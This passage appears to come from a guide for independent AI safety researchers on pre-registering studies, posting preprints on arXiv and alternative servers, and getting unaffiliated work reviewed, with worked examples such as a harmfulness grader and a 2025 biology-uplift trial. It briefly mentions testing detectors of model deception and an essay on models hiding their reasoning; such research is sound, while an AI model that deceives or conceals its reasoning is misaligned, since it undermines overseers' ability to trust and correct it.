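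He needs a pilot run to find out whether the grader works, but if he tried 100 prompts on both models, he would have a fair idea of the result before he registered anything. He could avoid this by piloting only the base model, on prompts outside the main set. He would then learn whether 10% is a sensible guess, but not how the models differ. If he has already seen some of the fine-tuned model's answers, he should say so in the plan.

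Tomas's plan includes only one training run, so he can learn whether this fine-tuned model is more harmful, but not whether fine-tuning on customer-service conversations usually has that effect. He would need several runs to answer the broader question.

### When a model disappears halfway through

Suppose the company withdraws the version of the grader that Tomas registered after it has graded the answers to 410 prompts. He has saved all the answers, so he grades the full set again with an open-weight model. He now has two sets of results:

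| Analysis | Base model harmful | Fine-tuned model harmful | Only the base model harmful | Only the fine-tuned model harmful | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered grader, first 410 prompts | 41 (10.0%) | 58 (14.1%) | 14 | 31 | 0.016 |
| Replacement grader, all 690 prompts | 80 (11.6%) | 96 (13.9%) | 28 | 44 | 0.08 |

The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the two models were equally harmful. It is below 0.05 in the first row but not in the second. An honest report would say something like this:

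> I registered one grader for all 690 prompts. Its provider withdrew it after it had graded 410, and I had no plan for that. I chose a replacement before comparing the two models, and used it to grade all 690. The difference between the models was significant with the first grader but not with the second, so I do not count the hypothesis as confirmed.

Without registering the study, he could have published only the first row, and readers would have had no reason to ask about the other 280 prompts. He would have been better off naming a backup grader in the plan and saying which result would count.

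A backup doesn't help if the company withdraws the model being studied. Ana, who is testing chatbots' medical advice, could collect all the answers within a few days and grade them later. If a company withdrew a model before she finished, she could report the results for the prompts she had completed and explain why she stopped, but she could not treat a successor as the same model.

### Whether registration changes the results

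The largest differences come from Registered Reports. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 Registered Reports and 152 ordinary papers in psychology. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

Scheel and colleagues think that Registered Reports probably have fewer false positives, less selective publication, or both. But researchers may also choose the format when they doubt a hypothesis, perhaps to check someone else's surprising claim. So we can't use the gap to work out what proportion of ordinary findings are false.

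The lower success rate doesn't seem to come from duller or weaker work. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a comparison in which 353 researchers rated 29 Registered Reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics, and found the Registered Reports much more rigorous and no less novel.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. All the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, were in the public trial registry before publication, and the later trials' researchers had to declare the main outcome in advance.

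Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 later trials had a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If the researchers running those trials had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, about half the trials could have looked successful, close to the earlier rate of 57%. This is good evidence that choosing outcomes late can produce apparent successes, but it doesn't prove that registration caused the whole fall in the success rate. Because every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, Kaplan and Irvin could not separate the effect of registration from the effects of anything else that changed around 2000, such as a shortage of promising new heart drugs.

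Ordinary registration, which involves no reviewers, has a weaker record. Psychologists compared 193 registered studies with 193 similar unregistered ones. The registered studies had larger samples and more often included a power calculation, but their proportion of positive results was not clearly lower.

One reason may be that researchers often depart from their plans without saying so. PLOS Blogs reports that Aline Claesen and colleagues checked 27 of the first studies to earn a registration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. Only three had followed their plans completely or disclosed every departure. Fourteen included unregistered analyses, which the researchers disclosed in only three cases. Many of the departures were trivial, but five studies left out results of registered analyses.

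A registered plan can also be too vague to help. In economics, Abel Brodeur and colleagues found no sign that registration alone reduced p-hacking in randomised trials, but p-hacking seemed less common when researchers had also filed a full analysis plan. If Tomas registers only "I will compare the models' safety", he can still choose any of the ten measures later. He could make his plan easy to check by including a table in the paper that lists each registered analysis and the page where its result appears. Someone still has to read the table, and getting unaffiliated work checked is a separate problem.

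### Machine learning's experiments with registration

Machine-learning researchers already guard against fooling themselves by dividing their data into a training set, a validation set for comparing versions of the model, and a test set that they should use only once, at the end. If they adjust the model after seeing its test score and then test it again, the new score will probably overstate the model's performance.

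Hofman and colleagues designed a registration form around this routine. Researchers fill in the first part before training, stating the question, the outcome, the data, the measure of success and the simpler methods they will compare their model with. They fill in the second part after choosing a final model but before touching the test set, describing the model and any changes to the first part. The form suits Tomas's deception detector because he can try as many versions as he likes on the training data and still register the final test.

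To see how people would use the form, the team watched six PhD students build a model that predicted depression in teenagers from survey answers. The students could choose from 12 outcomes, and several needed reminders to commit to their choices. One later decided a different way of filling in missing answers would be better, but stuck with the registered method.

The researchers then asked what each student would do if the test score were disappointing. Three would have kept to the plan. The other three, despite having just used the form, described going back to the test data in ways that could bias the result unless they reported doing so. With only six students and an artificial 90-minute task, the study can't show how common this is, but it suggests that a form is not enough for someone who doesn't understand its purpose.

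Before this, organisers had held pre-registration workshops in 2020 and 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They reviewed and accepted papers before the authors ran the experiments. Hofman and colleagues point out that this makes the workshops closer to Registered Reports than to ordinary pre-registration, and harder to organise because they needed enough qualified reviewers.

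Van Miltenburg and colleagues wanted both practices in natural language processing, the study of software that handles human language. They searched the field's main archive and found only four papers that mentioned pre-registration, two of which shared a plan of their own. They wrote separate questions for different kinds of study. Before examining a system's errors, for example, a researcher would state which errors they expect, how they will choose the outputs to look at, and how many people will judge them. AI safety researchers could use the same questions when they read through transcripts looking for deception, because striking examples are easier to remember than dull ones.

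Gundersen (2021) concludes in *The Case Against Registered Reports* that, despite the title, he cannot build a case against them. He considers and rejects several excuses AI researchers might give, including that most of their work is theoretical or that it is already rigorous enough. In an earlier survey, he and a colleague found that 81% of papers at top AI conferences were experimental.

Gundersen does think the format is wrong for some work. Mathematical theory like Vanessa Kosoy's has no experimental results to hide from the researcher. Exploratory experiments come before there is a hypothesis to test. Researchers racing to publish a new idea may not want to wait for an extra review. Most AI conferences have one deadline and one round of reviews, which leaves no time to run an experiment between two stages of review. He therefore recommended the format to journals but did not argue for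 it at conferences.

None of the 20 leading AI journals he checked in 2021 accepted Registered Reports, and he ended by asking where anyone could submit the first one in AI. Peer Community In Registered Reports opened that spring and may be an answer, though Tomas should also check the journals' current rules. Others have since taken up the idea for practical uses of machine learning. *Taming the Beast*, for example, recommends Registered Reports to limit how freely researchers can change their methods.

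### The biology-novice trial

A large AI safety experiment from 2025 shows what registration can add to a result that people might want to exaggerate in either direction. Researchers at Active Site, an organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory skills that someone could misuse to make a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

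The study's 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience and were assigned at random to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading language models of mid-2025. Over eight weeks, the participants tried five tasks with harmless materials. The staff who judged their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The registered main outcome was whether someone completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. In Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the team explains that a person who fails at any one of these could not construct a virus from start to finish. The table separates that outcome from the other results:

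| Result | With language models | Internet only | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | Registered main outcome, p = 0.759 |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% | Planned secondary outcome, p = 0.059 |
| Same task, counting only people with good attendance | 79.7% | 62.5% | Planned supporting analysis, p = 0.025 |
| Success at a "typical" task, from a model combining all five | 1.42 times the other group's rate, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 | – | Chosen after the results |

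Without a registered main outcome, the researchers could have led with the third row and announced that language models significantly help beginners grow cells. They tested four secondary outcomes without adjusting for multiple tests, reasoning that each measured a different skill. If the four tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 19%. Counting only people who attended regularly can also undo the balance created by random assignment, because the models may affect who keeps coming.

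The estimate of 1.42 is a useful clue, but the team chose that analysis after finding that few people had completed the tasks. The range runs from a moderate drop in success to more than a doubling. Journalists and policymakers who quote the number should say that it was not the registered result.

Hong and colleagues say they filed the first plan on AsPredicted, as number 235922, before participants began. They filed a detailed analysis plan, number 249463, after the study started but before anyone analysing the data knew who was in which group. They also published links to the plans and the code, so readers can compare them with the paper.

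The paper discloses several changes to the plans. The team replaced the registered statistical test with one better suited to small numbers of successes. After the study, they lowered the standard for producing the virus to a fifth of the original amount, because participants had received too little DNA to meet the original standard easily. They made this change before learning who was in which group, so they could not easily have used it to favour one side, although they may have known how few people had succeeded overall.

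Registering the plan could not make up for the study's low success rates. From pilot simulations, the team had predicted that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the language-model group would complete the core tasks. The actual rates were so much lower that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result therefore doesn't show that language models made no difference, and newer models might help more.

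The researchers also asked other people to commit to predictions in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a survey of 30 people with a record of accurate forecasts, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. While the trial was running, the respondents predicted its results and recorded how different results would change their estimates of biological risk. This makes it harder for someone who expected a large effect to say afterwards that a small one is just as worrying.

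Few independent researchers could run a trial like this. If all 153 participants had attended all 39 four-hour sessions at a hypothetical $20 an hour, their pay alone would have come to about $477,000. One of the twelve authors, Adam Howes, lists himself as independent, so joining a larger team is one way to take part. Tomas can copy the forecasting idea at almost no cost by asking three people to predict his result and writing down what he would conclude from each possible outcome.

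### When it is worth registering on a short grant

Tomas will spend much of his first three months exploring. He will look inside models, notice odd patterns and change his mind, and a fixed plan would get in the way. Van Miltenburg and colleagues accept that researchers often find their best hypotheses by looking at the data. They suggest registering a follow-up test on new data once there is a specific hypothesis to check.

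Tomas could spend ten weeks exploring how one model represents deception, then register a plan to test his best idea on a second model and a new set of lies. In the paper, he would label the first part exploratory and the second part confirmatory. A student in the study by Hofman and colleagues worried that registration would have prevented an earlier discovery about how language models behave, then realised that the work had been exploratory and hadn't needed a plan.

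Van Miltenburg and colleagues say from experience that a registry entry adds little work, since much of the plan can go straight into the methods section. If writing it takes Tomas two days, that is under 2% of the working days in a six-month grant. He could easily lose more time repeating a single experiment because he forgot to save the model version. A Registered Report makes more sense when the experiment is expensive, or when people are likely to distrust the result because of who paid for it.

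Tomas should check the funder's call and the grant agreement to see whether he has to register. The biology trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body. Hong and colleagues consulted the funders on parts of the design but gave them no authority over it, which suggests that registering was the team's own decision.

Tomas could attach his registered plan to the final report that a funder such as BlueDot requires, and list what he changed, even if the funder doesn't ask for the plan. If he also linked to the plan in his next application, a reviewer who has never heard of him could check whether he did what he promised.

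## Posting a preprint without an institution

Suppose Tomas has carried out his registered plan to test a published deception-detection method on two open-weight models, and found that it misses too many lies. The registry holds only the plan, but he can share his results within days by posting the complete paper as a preprint. A conference might take months to judge it.

AI researchers mostly post preprints on arXiv, a free server that started in 1991 and now holds more than 3 million papers. Its volunteer moderators check that each submission belongs there but don't peer review it. A first-time author also needs an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the paper's subject area.

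### Getting an account and an endorsement

Tomas can register with an ordinary email address and describe himself as an independent researcher. He should not name the company he has left or the university where he once studied as his affiliation. According to arXiv's *Identity and Affiliation*, a claimed affiliation must be current, and arXiv can permanently suspend someone who misrepresents theirs.

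He then starts a submission and chooses a category. A paper about what happens inside a model would probably go under machine learning, but he can check which categories the papers he cites are in. He needs to choose before he looks for an endorser, because an endorsement for one subject doesn't cover an unrelated one.

arXiv emails him a request that he can forward to possible endorsers. An endorser must have written a certain number of papers in the same or closely related subjects, and only papers submitted between three months and five years ago count. The number varies by subject, but arXiv aims to include anyone who has been active in the field for a few years. The endorser must also have registered as an author of those papers. A famous professor who last posted in 2020 would not qualify, while a PhD student with several recent papers might.

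Ideally, Tomas would ask someone he knows who works on the subject to endorse him. Otherwise, *Math Endorsement*, arXiv's guide for mathematicians, recommends starting with recent papers that his paper cites. A link under each abstract shows which of its authors can endorse, and the submitter's email address appears under the submission history.

The endorser should either know Tomas or see his paper. They judge only whether the paper suits the subject, and don't have to read it closely or check the results. They should refuse if the author doesn't know the basic facts of the field or the work has no connection to current research. They can also ignore the request. If they answer no, arXiv records a negative vote, but it doesn't tell the author how anyone voted.

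arXiv considers it inappropriate to email a large number of people at once or to keep asking the same person. Tomas could write to one or two people at a time, with a message like this:

> Dear Dr Okafor, I'm an independent researcher, and I tested your deception-detection method on two open-weight models. It missed 41% of the planted lies in one of them. I'd like to post the paper under machine learning on arXiv, but I need an endorsement because it's my first. You would only be confirming that the paper belongs in that category, not that the results are right. I've attached the draft, and the endorsement link is below. I'll understand if you'd rather not.

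If a quarter of the people a researcher asks for an endorsement say yes, he would have to ask eight to have a 90% chance of getting one. At two a week, that takes a month, so he should start asking while he is still finishing the paper.

A co-author who can already post in the category could submit the paper instead. They must be a genuine author, because arXiv accepts submissions from third parties only in limited cases. Tomas may still need an endorser for the first paper he submits himself. In mathematics, someone who has claimed a co-authored paper gets an automatic endorsement only if they also have an institutional email address, and computer science may apply the same test.

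### From submission to announcement

Tomas uploads the paper's source files, checks the PDF that arXiv produces from them, enters the title and abstract, and submits. arXiv's *Submission Guidelines* require authors who write in LaTeX, the typesetting system that most computer scientists use, to upload their LaTeX files rather than a finished PDF. arXiv also rejects papers with missing figures and doesn't accept file names that contain spaces.

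An independent researcher who posts a preprint on arXiv has to give arXiv an irrevocable licence to distribute it. Under arXiv's basic licence the researcher keeps most other rights, while a Creative Commons attribution licence would let anyone republish or translate the paper if they credit the researcher. Before agreeing to either, the researcher should check that their fiscal sponsor doesn't own the work and that their grant agreement doesn't require a particular licence.

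Once announced, the paper stays on arXiv. arXiv considers removing a paper only if the submitter had no legal right to agree to the licence. This matters in AI safety, where a paper may include prompts that get round a model's safeguards. If Tomas has found a serious weakness, he should tell the developer and remove any dangerous details before he posts the paper.

A moderator then looks at the content and category. Moderators are volunteers with the highest degree in their field, usually a PhD. They can accept the paper, move it to another category, put it on hold or decline it, but they can't give the author feedback. Some holds have technical causes, so *Why is my submission on Hold?* tells authors to check for broken references, line numbers and PDF text that can't be copied. Tomas can contact arXiv if the hold lasts more than 48 hours.

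If nothing goes wrong, a paper submitted to arXiv by 14:00 New York time on a Tuesday appears at 20:00 that day, and one submitted an hour later appears on Wednesday. *Availability of submissions* explains that arXiv assigns a paper's permanent number only when it announces the paper. arXiv never backdates the number, so a paper submitted in late January and held for a week will have a February number. If Tomas wants to cite the preprint in a grant application, he should submit it at least two weeks before the deadline, in case arXiv puts it on hold.

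A researcher can correct a preprint at any time. Changes made before it is announced don't create a new version. After that, the researcher should replace the preprint instead of submitting a second one, and readers will be able to see both versions under the same number. Researchers can replace a preprint as often as they like up to version 5, then once a week.

### What arXiv changed in a year

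On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced that its computer-science section would take review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer reviewed and accepted them. A review article summarises other people's research, and a position paper argues for an opinion. arXiv generally doesn't count acceptance at a conference workshop as sufficient review. According to the news site 404 Media, the section was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many of them little more than annotated lists of papers.

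The rule doesn't require peer review for ordinary research papers, though early reports made it sound broader. 404 Media later corrected its story to make this clear. In a passage that a reader quoted on Slashdot (2025), a technology news and discussion site, arXiv denied that it had changed its policy. Reviews and position papers had never been on its list of accepted types, and moderators had let in the few good ones at their discretion. That discretion had favoured known researchers, so an unknown researcher probably had less to lose from the change.

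Since 21 January 2026, first-time authors have needed more than an institutional email address to submit to arXiv. Before then, someone with an address at a known university usually got an automatic endorsement. Some of arXiv's help pages still describe the old arrangement, which no longer applies. Library Learning Space (2026) reported that Ralph Wijers, chair of arXiv's editorial council, said AI had produced a large share of the fraudulent submissions. He said the rule was mostly meant to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish.

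Since 11 February, arXiv has required a full English text for every paper, so authors who write in another language must supply a complete translation. Physics Today (2026) reports that arXiv's blog post announcing the rule drew more than 45 comments opposing it within weeks, which arXiv's administrators called record pushback. The spread of free translation software was the deciding factor in adopting the rule. arXiv accepts machine translation if it is faithful to the original, according to the trade publication Slator.

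On 14 May, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer-science section, announced one-year bans for authors who post machine-written text without checking it. The evidence has to be "incontrovertible", such as a reference to a paper that doesn't exist or a chatbot's remark left in the text. CERN Courier (2026) gives the example of a chatbot's instruction to fill in the real numbers. According to ETV Bharat (2026), a moderator flags the paper and a section chair must confirm the evidence before arXiv bans anyone. The author can appeal. After the year ends, a journal or conference must accept each of the author's papers before arXiv will take it.

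Authors may still use AI tools, but they must report any significant use, and each author is responsible for everything in the paper. Relying on machine translation is therefore risky for authors with poor English, who may not notice if the software changes a claim. Asking a fluent colleague to compare the translation with the original reduces this risk.

arXiv became an independent non-profit on 1 July, after 25 years at Cornell University. It hopes to raise money and update its technology more easily on its own. For authors, little changed immediately, and submitting a paper works as it did before.

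arXiv's most recent change, which took effect on 1 October, limits each person to two new submissions per month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), Kat Boboris called the limit a stopgap while arXiv works out what to expect of authors who use advanced AI tools. arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers. The Russian news site The Insider (2026) reports that submissions to the artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold over those two years.

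A paper counts only toward the monthly limit of the person who uploads it, so the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns uploading. Someone working alone can't do that, but few people finish more than two papers a month. According to The Insider, papers that moderators decline still count because they have already taken up moderators' time. An author who splits one study into three thin papers could therefore reach the limit without getting anything posted.

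### Who can still post

The effect of these rules depends mostly on the kind of paper. The table, based partly on *Policies for specific content types*, shows how arXiv's computer-science section treats different kinds of work by a first-time author with no institution.

| Work | What the author needs |
|---|---|
| A new experiment, including one that found nothing | One endorser |
| A new mathematical result about AI | One endorser, possibly in mathematics instead |
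| A comment on a paper already on arXiv | One endorser; each author may post only one comment per paper |
| A review of existing research | Acceptance by a peer-reviewed journal or conference, and one endorser |
| An essay on AI policy or on how to think about alignment | The same, if moderators consider it a position paper |
| A study plan with no results | arXiv does not normally accept proposals for future research |

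The restriction in the last row is one reason to keep plans and preprints separate. Tomas can link to his pre-registration from his arXiv paper, but he would need a different server to publish the plan itself as a protocol.

Noor, an imagined philosopher with no university post, has more trouble than Tomas. She has spent a six-month grant on an essay arguing that companies should not train models to hide their reasoning. Even if she finds an endorser on the first day, arXiv's moderators will probably classify the essay as a position paper. If she sends it to a conference that takes three months to decide, she may have to apply for her next grant without an arXiv paper to show. If the conference rejects the essay, she has to submit it elsewhere and wait again.

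She might avoid this problem by adding new research. If she compared how often several published models hide their reasoning and argued from the results, the paper would be a study with a policy conclusion. She could also write a short comment on an arXiv paper she disagrees with. Either would be worth doing only if it improved her argument, since moderators can also decline a paper that lacks significance.

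arXiv's reasons are strong. If someone can produce a plausible review in an afternoon, volunteers who read it carefully spend more time on it than its author did. An experiment also gives moderators something to look for, such as a method and results, while an essay may have only its prose, which language models are good at imitating. But the rule treats Noor's six months of thinking in the same way as the afternoon's work, and an unaffiliated author has no reputation to help moderators tell them apart.

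Independent researchers have complained mostly about endorsement. On the forum Hacker News, mindcrime supported the January rule's aims but found it distressing how much harder it would be for independent researchers to post a first paper. That complaint is only partly right, because someone with no institutional address could already be asked for an endorsement before January. Since January, newcomers at universities have had to find an endorser too. They can often ask their supervisor, while Tomas has to write to strangers who may now be getting more requests.

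Some independents can't easily find someone to endorse them. In January 2026, one researcher told arXiv that the system put people with disabilities at a disadvantage, and proposed that arXiv check unendorsed papers itself and admit them provisionally. By the researcher's account, arXiv replied that it could not make exceptions and kept no list of endorsers beyond what its site already shows. A provisional route would help people with good work but no contacts, but it would also take more of the moderators' time, which arXiv is already short of.

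### Other places to post

Authors who can't use arXiv, or don't want to wait for it, have several alternatives. Some of these services assign a DOI, a permanent code that still leads to a document if its web address changes. The table shows how each one usually works.

| Place | Screening | Permanent identifier | Who is likely to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Endorsement and moderation | arXiv number and DOI | Most AI researchers; search engines cover it well |
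| Zenodo, run by the physics laboratory CERN | No endorsement and no expert check before posting | DOI at once | Mainly people who have the link; academic search is patchy |
| OSF Preprints, run by the Center for Open Science | Varies between the servers it hosts | DOI | Social scientists and psychologists; academic search covers it |
| SSRN, owned by the publisher Elsevier | Staff check the paper before it appears | DOI | Economists, lawyers and policy researchers; academic search covers it |
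| PhilArchive | A basic check that the work is philosophy | A permanent record, not usually a DOI | Philosophers, through the PhilPapers index |
| LessWrong | Moderators check a new user's first posts | Web address only | People in AI safety, including some funders |
| Alignment Forum | Members only, though members can promote posts from LessWrong | Web address only | Alignment researchers |

A DOI makes a paper easy to cite but isn't evidence of its quality. Zenodo assigns DOIs regardless of quality, so a Zenodo link alone won't impress a reviewer who doesn't know the author. When arXiv tightened its rule on reviews and position papers, the Stanford Digital Repository invited Stanford authors to post them there and get a DOI immediately. Noor can also get a DOI immediately from Zenodo, but without Stanford's name on it.

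SSRN or PhilArchive would suit her essay better than arXiv. SSRN is the better choice if the essay is mainly about what regulators should require, because policy researchers are more likely to see it there, and PhilArchive is better if it is mostly about what counts as hiding one's reasoning. Both have less standing than arXiv among machine-learning researchers, but those researchers are not the main readers she needs.

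A researcher who posts on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the AI safety field publishes informal work, could get comments within hours. Some of the people who assess grants at Lightcone Commons probably read the site, since the same organisation runs both. Academics outside the field may never have heard of LessWrong, though, and a reviewer for a philosophy journal may not take a forum post seriously. People in the field take posts on the Alignment Forum more seriously because only members can post there directly. A newcomer's work appears there only if a member promotes it from LessWrong.

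Noor could post the essay on LessWrong, revise it after two weeks of criticism, and put the final version on PhilArchive for people to cite. Posting the same PDF on four servers would only split the citations among them. Before posting anything, she should check that her intended journal accepts work that is already public.

Machine-written submissions are a problem for these sites too. SocArXiv, a social-science server that runs on the OSF system, has no technical way to identify such papers, so its volunteers have to read them. It began requiring the submitting author to have an ORCID profile, a free public record that identifies a researcher and that an independent researcher can create in a few minutes. It also paused submissions of papers about AI for 90 days while a committee wrote a policy. The pause would have excluded even a careful AI safety study written without AI.

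LessWrong moderators usually reject a newcomer's first post if a language model seems to have written it, and they expect people who use a model to check and rework its output. Zenodo, SSRN and PhilArchive set their own rules, which can change quickly, so an author should read them on the day of posting. Noor would be wise to say in the essay which tools she used and for what, even where nobody requires it. If she used one only to correct her grammar, a sentence is enough.

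### How submissions fail

Choosing the wrong category is the least serious mistake. If Tomas puts his paper under artificial intelligence when it belongs under machine learning, a moderator can move it, which may delay the paper by only a few days. It is worse if he chooses a subject his endorsement doesn't cover, because he then needs another endorser. He should not pick an unsuitable category just because he hopes its moderators are less busy.

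Moderators can also decline the paper. Common reasons include that it is very short, is a course project, is a proposal with no results, or needs major revision. Since moderators don't give feedback, Tomas may have to guess what was wrong. He could ask an experienced author to read the paper before he does anything else, because arXiv looks more closely at later submissions from people whose papers it has declined.

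A researcher who thinks arXiv's moderators made a mistake can appeal. *Appealing a moderation decision* asks for the submission's number, earlier correspondence, a detailed description of the research and an explanation of how it fits the category. If the paper was declined, the appeal must include a PDF. The explanation of fit should point to the experiment and its results, since complaints about bias against independent researchers give the moderators no new information about the paper. arXiv sometimes considers an appeal only after a journal has accepted the paper.

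Invented references do the most damage. A one-year arXiv ban would last as long as two six-month grants, and the requirement for peer review continues afterwards. The research integrity experts in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) supported the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. Many invented references may therefore get through, but anyone who later looks one up in Tomas's preprint can report it, and that person might be a funder.

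A researcher whose preprint has 50 references can look up each one and check that it exists, lists the right authors and supports the sentence that cites it. At three minutes each, this takes two and a half hours. They should also check references that a co-author added, since every author is responsible for the whole paper. Because readers can usually download the source files from arXiv, the researcher should search those for leftover notes, including comments that don't appear in the PDF.

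A paper with no code or data can pass moderation and still fail to persuade anyone. A reader who has never heard of Tomas can't tell whether the detector missed 41% of the lies because the method is weak or because his code has a bug. He should publish the planted lies, the models' answers, the exact model versions and the script that produced his table, along with a link to his registered plan. arXiv has limited room for such files, but Zenodo will store them and give them a DOI. If some prompts could help people misuse a model, he can withhold them, explain why, and publish enough of the rest for someone to rerun the main test.

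## Getting unaffiliated work reviewed and checked

Tomas's preprint and registered plan don't show that his results are right, because nobody has yet checked how he carried out the test.

Suppose he planted 200 lies in one model and his script counted 82 misses, which gives the 41% in his abstract. But the detector crashed on 24 of the 200 lies, and the script counted each crash as a miss. Without the crashes, the detector missed 58 of 176 lies, or just under 33%. That is below the one-third limit in his plan, so the bug reverses his conclusion about that model. A reviewer who reads only the PDF would almost certainly miss the mistake, but might find it in an afternoon by running the code.

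### Where to get a paper checked

The table compares the main options. Most of the delays are rough estimates.

| Kind of check | Cost to the author | Likely delay | What it can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI review service | $30–$50 | About half an hour | Slips in the text and argument, along with some false alarms |
| A critic before release | A favour, or a few hundred dollars | A week or two | Design mistakes and missing earlier work |
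| Forum post | Nothing | Hours, if anyone replies | Whatever interested readers happen to notice |
| Workshop | Registration and travel | Weeks to a few months | Obvious flaws |
| Conference | Registration and travel | Several months | Weak comparisons and overstated claims |
| Journal with no fee | Nothing | Often months | The same, with more time to revise |
| Public code and data | A few days' work | Until someone takes an interest | Bugs, and numbers that don't follow from the data |
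| Replication by another team | Several weeks of someone's pay | Months | Results that depend on one team's choices |

Tomas should start with the checks he can finish before posting the paper. The best critic may be the researcher who invented the detector, since she would know at once if he had set it up wrong. But she has a reason to defend her method, so he should also ask someone with no stake in it. A specific question, such as whether he tested the right part of the model, will probably get a more useful answer than a request for general comments.

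An independent researcher who wants to pay a reviewer can use the rates from ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference. Its organisers offered $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one, according to the founders of the Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed journal for alignment research.

The founders also argue that experts rarely scrutinize any but the most popular work on forums, and that workshops filter papers poorly. They have an interest in promoting their journal, but the complaint about forums is plausible for an unknown author. If nobody comments on Tomas's post, he learns nothing about whether the paper is right. Submitting to a workshop has few drawbacks for him beyond the travel, because he can usually revise the paper afterwards and send it to a conference or journal.

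Many AI conferences take submissions through the website OpenReview. A new account without an institutional email address can take up to two weeks to be approved, according to Algorithmic Learning Theory's *Submission instructions*, so Tomas should open one well before he has a paper to send.

Theoretical work has another free option, the *Journal of Mathematical Philosophy*, which covers decision theory and the philosophy of AI (LMU Munich, *Journal of Mathematical Philosophy now accepts submissions*, 2026). Policy work can go to The Unjournal, which arranges evaluations of research that is already public. According to The Unjournal's *Team Discussion* (2026), in April its team was considering a faster track for AI governance and had not decided whether to cover technical safety.

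### Whether reviewers favour known names

In single-blind review, reviewers know who wrote a paper, but the authors don't know who is reviewing it. In double-blind review, neither side knows. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, compared the two at a conference on web search and data mining. They split the reviewers at random into two equal groups, only one of which could see authors' names, and assigned each of 500 papers two reviewers from each group.

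"Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review" used the scores of reviewers who couldn't see authors' names as a measure of a paper's quality, then checked whether reviewers who could see the names favoured well-known authors and institutions. For papers of equal quality, the odds of a positive review from reviewers who saw the names were 1.63 times as high if a paper had a famous author, 1.58 times for a top university and 2.10 times for Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. If an outsider's paper had a 20% chance of a positive review, an equally good paper from one of those companies would have about a 34% chance.

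Seeing authors' names also affected which papers people asked to review. Reviewers who could see the names volunteered for about 20 papers each, compared with 25 in the blind group, and favoured papers from top universities and companies. Some may have chosen a paper because they already admired the author's work, which could explain part of the difference in scores. The experiment ended before reviewers discussed the papers, so it can't show how many final decisions the names changed.

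Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, found a larger effect using a single finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. A journal invited 3,299 people to review it, and 534 sent reports. The researchers had preregistered the experiment, with a target of 100 reports for each version. The table covers the reviewers whose invitations named no author.

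| Name on the paper | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |

Other reviewers saw a name in the invitation. Those who agreed to review the paper knowing it was Inoua's were kinder to it, and its disadvantage compared with the anonymous version was no longer statistically significant. An unknown author may therefore lose less than the table suggests if the journal names authors when it invites reviewers.

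Neither experiment tested what happens when a paper lists its author as an independent researcher. Huber and colleagues kept the university the same, and Tomkins and colleagues compared top institutions with all the rest. In an older experiment by Rebecca Blank with 1,498 economics papers, however, authors outside academia did better when reviewers could see their names, according to Tomkins and colleagues. That group probably included economists at central banks and government agencies, so the result is a poor guide to how reviewers treat someone with no employer.

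The wider evidence is mixed too. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* looked at 21,535 articles from 71 computer-science conferences and found that newcomers had a smaller share of the papers at conferences where reviewers could see authors' names. Those conferences may differ in other ways that affect newcomers. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* reports much less favouritism in reviews of abstracts. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* notes that controlled experiments are few and can reach incompatible conclusions. A famous name probably helps, but nobody has measured how much having no affiliation hurts.

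Luck also plays a large part in which papers are accepted. At the 2017 conference, the scores of two blind reviewers of the same paper had a correlation of only 0.38, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. A separate experiment at NeurIPS, then called NIPS, suggested that a second committee would accept only 38–64% of the papers the first had accepted. If a conference rejects Tomas's paper, he can't tell from that one decision whether the cause was bias, bad luck or a weak paper.

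### What a public preprint does to blind review

Huber and colleagues didn't put their paper online until they had all the reviewers' reports, because a reviewer could have found the authors by searching for the title. Tomas's paper is already on arXiv. A reviewer at a double-blind conference who looks it up will see his name and the words "independent researcher".

Blinding can also fail without a preprint. Tomkins and colleagues cite research in which software identified an anonymous paper's author 40–50% of the time, and 80% of the time when the author had at least 100 publications. Famous authors are therefore easier to recognise than Tomas, and may keep some of their advantage even when the conference hides names.

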